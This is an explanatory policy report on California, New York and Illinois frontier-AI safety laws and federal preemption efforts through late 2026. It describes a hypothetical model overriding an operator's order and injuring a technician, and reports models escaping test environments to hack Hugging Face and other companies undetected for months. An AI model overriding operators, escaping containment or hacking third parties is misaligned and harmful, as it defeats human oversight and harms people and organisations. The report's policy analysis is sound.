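SB 53 requires a large developer to report a loss of control over a frontier model that causes bodily injury, even if the model has never been released to the public. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to run the cooling equipment in one of its data centres. If an operator ordered the model to stop a fan for repairs, and the model overrode the order and restarted it, breaking a technician's arm, the developer would have to report the incident.

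If the model still controls the equipment and could seriously injure someone else, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Either way, it must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of the discovery, by 18 March. The report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report if it learns more.

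The office must review the report and may pass it on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. Journalists cannot obtain it, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public would learn of the case only through an anonymised yearly summary, which the office must produce from January 2027.

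If the technician sees the fan start and jumps clear, the same model failure hurts nobody, so it is not a loss of control that the company must report. The company would have to report the failure only if the model had also deceived it in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

A member of the company's safety team who learns that managers are hiding the broken arm can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The company may not retaliate. If it fires the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

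These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The injured technician would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor hired to test the model. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That law helps less when the danger is legal, and a reckless decision may well be legal under SB 53 if the company's framework does not rule it out.

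Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, for which $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A start-up with $400 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must also report critical incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to.

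### The first year

Most major developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required it. The legislature acknowledged this in the law but found that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. For companies that already had a framework, the main change in January 2026 was that withdrawing it or quietly ignoring it became illegal.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies have complied, because the incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and the first yearly summaries of incidents and of whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. The Department of Technology must also make its first recommendations on who the law should cover by that month.

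Ziosi describes California as still at the beginning of implementing SB 53 in November 2026. Unsettled questions include how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The state has begun to hire people who can answer these questions, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report before joining the Office of Emergency Services.

### The break-ins of 2026

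In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, and the public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Pho reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

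The threshold is high because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. A break-in that exposes a company's data but injures nobody does not fit the first or third kind. It fits the second only if a catastrophic risk has materialised, and the law counts harm as catastrophic only above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The fourth kind is the closest match because the agents had defeated their developers' security controls. But defeating a control does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer, and a company can argue that hacking one website does not show an increased risk of catastrophe.

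Earlier drafts of the bill might have covered the break-ins. One change on the Assembly committee's list limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm", so industry opposition probably contributed to the gap. There is also a practical reason for a narrow definition, because an office that receives a report of every minor malfunction may miss the important ones.

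Even a broader definition would not have made developers report incidents they had not detected. The 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and some agents had been hacking other companies for months before anyone noticed. SB 53 could in principle cover a failure to detect an incident if the company had promised monitoring in its safety framework and not carried it out. However, Constantin cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face hack fell outside the state's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules.

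Wiener concluded that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill addressed the problem more directly, because it required safeguards before training, a means of shutdown and an outside auditor. It is uncertain whether these would have stopped the agents. A shutdown switch is little use until someone knows a model has escaped, but an auditor might have noticed weak containment before the test began.

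OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

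Even in a race, a leading developer can have reason to ask for stricter rules. A rule that also binds OpenAI's American competitors puts it at less of a disadvantage than a promise that only OpenAI keeps. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a binding rule means that no one it covers can choose to be lax. OpenAI was also under pressure to show that it had responded to the hack.

### Newsom's order and the audit laws

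In early September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates state certification for "independent verification organizations", which review models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, as Lost Coast Outpost points out. The laws tighten the rules for auditors, but for AI developers they only make a later audit requirement more practical. The earlier draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 because there weren't enough qualified auditors, and certification weakens that reason for delay.

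*Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first requirements of the auditor law. The six companies in the federal accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, so their first auditors will start work before California has certified anyone.

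The order also told the agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether the state should change its laws in four ways:

- Large frontier developers would have to let verification organisations work inside their labs and carry out periodic audits.
- An outside organisation would have to verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an outside organisation would keep testing whether it works.
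- The definition of a critical safety incident would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent break-ins.

The first and third items revive parts of SB 1047, and the fourth would close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. The order itself instructs only state agencies, so it puts no duties on companies.

Newsom's order cites as reasons the break-ins, apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, and calls from within the industry for slower development and stricter regulation. In it, he also blames the president and congressional leaders for failing to act. He describes California as dominant in AI, with 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, and treats this as compatible with regulation, whereas Trump cites American dominance as a reason to avoid regulating. Newsom may also have had a political motive, since he is a likely candidate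 for president in 2028 and the break-ins had alarmed the public.

*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The state published the recommendations on 18 November. They would let state officials order the immediate emergency shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This goes further than requiring companies to build a shutdown switch, because it would give the state the power to use it.

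### Bills for the 2027 session

On 7 December 2026, newly sworn-in lawmakers introduced several bills that build on the recommendations. None of them is law. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White expects the session to begin in earnest on 4 January 2027.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 in 2025. In *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bills, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with evaluators inside the labs and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. It would also count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances.

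Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more drastic. It would limit the share of computing power that frontier developers can devote to using AI for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for such research. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities advance. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and appears to be the bill that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary halt to self-improving AI.

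California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bills, but one at OpenAI doubts that a cap on the share of computing is the right measure.

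SB 27 would be a much harder test of the strong claim than SB 53. Publishing a safety framework hardly slows a company down, whereas a cap on AI research would directly limit how fast American developers can advance while their Chinese competitors face no cap. If the bill passes, Newsom's successor will decide whether to sign it, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

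## How did New York and Illinois follow California?

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed a much stricter frontier-model bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it to resemble California's law. In 2026 Illinois copied most of both laws and added the yearly independent audit that California had dropped. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

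### New York's original bill

Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. When the Senate passed it on 12 June 2025, Gounardes (2025) compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except for training and testing. Large developers had to put "appropriate safeguards"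 in place before deploying a model and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The bill did not define how likely a catastrophe had to be before the risk became unreasonable. The developer would have made that judgement first, and the attorney general could have sued if she disagreed. Negligence law also uses a reasonableness standard, but courts have applied it to cars and medicines for generations and have almost no experience with frontier models. Hochul's main objection was similar. She wrote in her signing memo that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

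### What the amendments changed

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval depended on the legislature passing amendments she had already agreed on with its leaders. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They repealed the original text and added Article 44-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, to the state's General Business Law.

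| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Models with an unreasonable risk | Deployment banned | No ban |
| Threshold for a catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
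| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or events such as a failure of controls that show an increased risk of it | The four kinds in SB 53, three of which require actual harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney general can seek them | Not provided for |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Required |
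| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The loss of the ban matters most. Even if a company's own tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the final act allows the company to release the model as long as it follows its own safety framework and summarises the results honestly. The act does not require the framework to prohibit such a release.

The new revenue test also exempts some companies from the main duties. A start-up that has spent $300 million on training but has little revenue would have been a large developer under the June text. It now has only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer, and the attorney general cannot fine it under the act. The amendments also dropped a provision on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The June text covered the smaller model if distillation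 used more than $5 million of computing.

A few changes went the other way. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 casualties to just over 50, and registration was new.

New York's final act shares the narrower definition of an incident that, within months, failed to cover the AI break-ins of July 2026. The June text required a report when a model's technical controls failed critically, or when a model acted in ways no user had asked for, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That could well have covered the Hugging Face hack. New York might still not have been able to demand a report, because both versions cover only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*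 (Narayan, 2026).

The stricter June text seems to have been formally in force for just over a week before Hochul signed the amendments. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a copy of one section of the original statute, gives its effective date as 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amendments eight days later.

The amendments loosened New York's law and delayed it by more than nine months from the original schedule. The state still tightened its rules relative to January 2024, when it had no frontier-model law.

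The amendments are weak evidence that rivalry with China loosened the law. Hochul said she objected to vague drafting, and she addressed it by copying a law that California already had. Federal pressure may have played a part, because Trump had signed an order that month creating a task force to challenge state AI laws. Competition between states for AI companies is less likely to explain the amendments. The act applies to any model that operates in New York, wherever its developer is based, so a company cannot escape it by moving its offices. Carruthers and Lamoreaux regard the ability to escape a rule by moving as a condition for a regulatory race.

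### What the final law requires

New York's act uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. It also requires the safety framework to cover the same ten topics, and the transparency report that accompanies a new model to include the same information. Unlike SB 53, it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which gives the attorney general a stronger case against a company whose framework is vague.

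A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days, but has the same 24-hour deadline when danger is imminent. Members of the public can also report incidents.

Journalists and researchers cannot obtain the companies' reports, which are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The same exemption covers the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must file, as in California. From January 2028 the state will produce a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents.

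Large developers must also register, which California does not require. They file a disclosure statement listing their addresses, contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. They must renew the statement at least every two years. Without a current one, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a licence, except that companies do not have to pass a safety test to register. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

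The attorney general can seek larger fines when a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. These fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

New York's law could also become stricter over time, because the office that administers it can write regulations and may consider extra requirements for what companies report or publish.

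### The new office and the enforcement unit

That regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other department staff were already working on the act, and more full-time employees were due to join over the following months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Large developers fund the office, each paying a share set by the department, so it depends less on the state budget.

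DIGIT opened its online registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the governor's announcement named no companies, but the act requires DIGIT to publish a list of those that have filed.

A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, led by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT handles registration and incident reports and can impose the daily penalties, while James's office brings the lawsuits. The ASSET Unit will also enforce other state AI laws and provide technical expertise for investigations across the attorney general's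 office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

The RAISE Act contains no protection for whistleblowers. In September the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James publicised an online portal where tech workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, but the portal does not stop companies from firing workers who use it.

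### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois moved much faster than New York. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Senate Bill 315 stalled in April 2025. In May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments, and both chambers passed the bill within about two weeks, the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Republicans in both chambers sponsored the Illinois bill, although a Republican president was trying to stop states from regulating AI. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), on the Illinois Senate Republicans' website, describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. The legislature voted before the break-ins of July 2026, so public alarm about them cannot explain the result.

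The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions from the two earlier laws, often word for word. Its whistleblower rules resemble California's and protect the same narrow group of safety employees. It shares New York's registration requirement, fines and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although companies must renew their registration every year. They send the reports to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

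The main addition is the audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check that it has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Because the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the auditor has to check that too. The process works as follows:

1. The company chooses an auditor with experience in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.
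2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy and sends the redacted copy to the state.

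Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to independent verification. However, the auditor verifies compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. The company can also switch from a strict auditor to a more lenient one the next year, because the act requires only that the auditor be competent and independent.

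Even so, Illinois's audit requirement is the first in any of the three states, and anyone can read the published summaries. The six companies in the federal accord have promised to hire external auditors a year earlier than Illinois requires, but only Illinois can fine a company for not having an audit.

Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework start in 2028. The delay for the framework makes little practical difference because California already requires the same companies to have one.

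### The three laws compared

All three laws impose their main duties on the same large frontier developers, require them to publish a framework, and keep incident reports out of public records.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
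| Registration | None | At least every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety employees | None in the act | Safety employees |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The three states' rules are equal in coverage. Illinois has the strictest requirements for outside verification, and New York and Illinois can impose heavier sanctions than California. None of the three states bans the release of dangerous models, although California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 text both included such a ban.

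AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California's expert group gave much the same reason. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not justify the states' decision to leave out a ban on unreasonable risk, since such a ban is not a detailed rule either.

### Sharing incident reports

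An incident at a frontier developer will probably concern more than one state, but the reports are confidential and the three laws differ on who else may see them. New York's office can send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states. Illinois officials can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which probably means Illinois agencies. California's law has a similar list.

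New York is therefore the natural place to start a shared system. If New York passed on each report immediately, California could learn of an incident up to twelve days before its own reporting deadline. Narayan argues that New York could do this without new legislation by using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. This is easier because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator.

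Sharing a report with another state carries a legal risk of disclosure, because New York can exempt the report from its own public records law but not from the other state's. A company might fear that journalists could obtain its report there, so New York would need assurances before sending anything.

### One standard or a patchwork?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats the three laws as versions of one template and sees a common state-level model emerging (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, describe the Illinois act as part of "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws" (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

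For the duties on frontier developers, the first description is more accurate so far. If a model injured someone and the developer confirmed on 1 March 2027 that this was a critical safety incident, reports would be due in New York and Illinois by 4 March and in California by 16 March. All three states require the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, so the company could send the same report to every office by 4 March. It could also publish one framework that satisfies all three laws. It would still have the nuisance of two registrations and several regulators, but no state requires what another forbids. If the company reported to nobody, three attorneys general could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which would total at most 0.6 percent of its annual revenue.

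The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law. DIGIT can write regulations that the other states lack, and it may interpret the shared wording differently. California's AB 1, with its lower compute threshold, would cover models that New York and Illinois do not. Hochul has also raised the idea of a "kill switch" for New York. Each change would raise companies' costs, even if they could still comply everywhere by following the strictest rule.

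A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine America's "ability to lead in the global AI race", and added, "The most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". If the official is right that the strictest states can dictate national policy, one state can raise the standard for the whole country, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

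## Have federal attempts to override state AI laws succeeded?

As of early December 2026, no federal attempt has legally overridden a state AI law. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. President Trump then issued an executive order, which led the Justice Department to support two lawsuits and the Commerce Department to threaten states' broadband funding. Neither lawsuit has produced a ruling against a state. Colorado narrowed its AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it, but the state had started to reconsider the law long before the challenge.

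### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can pass a statute that expressly preempts, or overrides, state AI laws. A federal law can also preempt a state law by implication, for example when a company cannot obey both. If Congress has passed no relevant law, states are generally free to regulate.

A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order. An order instructs federal agencies, which have only the powers and money that Congress gives them. The president can have the Justice Department sue a state, but a judge decides whether the state's law is valid. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made this objection within days of Trump's order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes him as writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate'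 state laws".

The Justice Department can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for example by putting too heavy a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made the trade argument harder to win in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court let California keep a ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. New York's frontier-model law would raise a similar question because it covers models that companies develop in California.

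### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban did not replace state safety duties with federal ones. Republicans used a budget bill because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes. Budget bills have to deal with federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the ban to broadband funding.

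State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected to a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz had negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and on artists' voices and likenesses. After she withdrew her support, the ban had no chance of passing, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But Republicans controlled both chambers and their leaders were calling for the United States to beat China, and they still could not pass the loosest AI proposal of the year. This is evidence against the strong claim that rivalry makes all governments loosen their rules.

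### The defence bill

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add a similar ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress passes every year. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump backed the attempt on social media and called for one federal standard: "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race."

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the measure "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter, an adviser at a civil rights group, told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defence and reflected how much technology companies were spending on lobbying. Congress passed the final bill in December without the ban.

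### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the importance of American leadership in AI. It set several agencies to work:

1. The attorney general would create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws.
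2. The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
3. States on the list would lose access to leftover federal broadband money. Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
4. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.
5. White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress to pass.

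The order's exception for child-safety laws covers only the fifth item, barring the advisers from proposing that Congress override those laws. It does not stop the task force from suing over such a law or the Commerce Department from listing one as onerous. The exception does show that the White House saw child safety as a poor issue to fight the states over.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats Trump's argument that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful.

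In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a second AI task force with a different purpose, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI, as Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### Lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring. It was the only state AI law that Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

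The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring some kinds of discrimination and permitting others. The law required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally putting people of one race or sex at a disadvantage, but it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

This argument is unrelated to China. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint also did not mention the law's effects on other states. Trump justified his order largely by the race for AI leadership, but the first case under his policy was about diversity. The Colorado suit is therefore weak evidence that rivalry drives preemption.

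No judge ruled on the argument. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On 14 May, before the court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to disclose their use of AI. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

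The second case went worse for the administration. Minnesota has banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn pictures of real people into nude images. A company that lets users make such images can owe up to $500,000, even if it didn't know they were doing so. xAI sued in July 2026 on free speech grounds. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

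In early September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's "nudification" ban, which xAI is challenging. He wrote that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an undisputed harm (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). Minnesota can enforce the law while the case continues, but xAI could still win.

Neither case concerned the frontier-model laws of California, New York or Illinois. Those laws mostly require companies to publish and report information about their safety practices, and they have no provision like the diversity exemption that the Justice Department challenged in Colorado. A challenge to them would have to rely on other grounds, such as interstate commerce or free speech.

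### The threat to broadband money

The 2021 infrastructure law created BEAD, a programme to bring fast internet to places without it. After states had planned their networks, about $21 billion was left, which they hoped to spend on other things. Trump's order made this money unavailable to states with onerous AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The threat depended on two documents due on 11 March 2026: the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and a notice setting out the funding conditions. The list had not appeared by late April, according to Jenner & Block. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, delayed its funding guidance so it could review comments. In June its head, Arielle Roth, told Congress that the guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband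 funds still on hold*, 2026).

In September the NTIA said some of the broadband money would go to homes and businesses that still lacked service. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that more guidance would not come soon. No state appears to have lost broadband money because of an AI law, although the long delay left all of them under threat of losing it.

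A state that did lose money could sue. The federal government may attach conditions to grants, but they must relate to the grant's purpose and must not be coercive. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* quotes an expert who saw the first requirement as the most interesting legal question. Trump's order tried to meet it by telling the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens the new broadband networks. That would be hard to explain for a law like SB 53, since requiring developers to report AI incidents doesn't stop anyone from building a network.

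California's own $1.42 billion construction grant came with a different condition. The state could not enforce many of its broadband rules for 14 years, including those on affordability and net neutrality (Dayen, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026). The grant would connect 270,000 households and businesses. California accepted the money in November 2026, but told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave this objection little weight (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). If the government attached a similar condition about AI laws, a state might find it just as hard to turn the money down.

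### The FTC's theory

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy that would treat some steering of chatbot answers as deception. In the draft, the agency argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under that reasoning, if a state law forced a company to make its chatbot give misleading answers, the company could not obey both that law and the federal ban on deception, so the federal ban would override the state law.

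The argument holds if such a conflict exists, but laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports do not force a model to mislead anyone. EPIC told the FTC that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement only sets out how an agency reads the law, and a court could disagree. The proposal had no direct effect on the states, although a company suing a state could cite a final version.

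### The federal bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The main bills that followed in the House would have placed substantial duties on AI developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call notes that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The bill would also have overridden California's requirement that developers summarise their training data.

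In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks much like California's and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fines could have reached $1 million a day, so a company that went 30 days without a framework could have owed $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

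Three of the six sponsors were Democrats, but other House Democrats opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and keep states from responding to new harms. His argument depends on states acting faster than Congress, which they have done so far. Three states have frontier-model laws, while Congress has never passed one.

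Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Under the bill, as Restrepo (2026) describes it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could change the threshold of 10^26 operations as technology developed. Developers would report safety incidents to the federal government, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. The largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers. That is stricter than Illinois's law, which lets a company pick any competent auditor with no financial ties to it.

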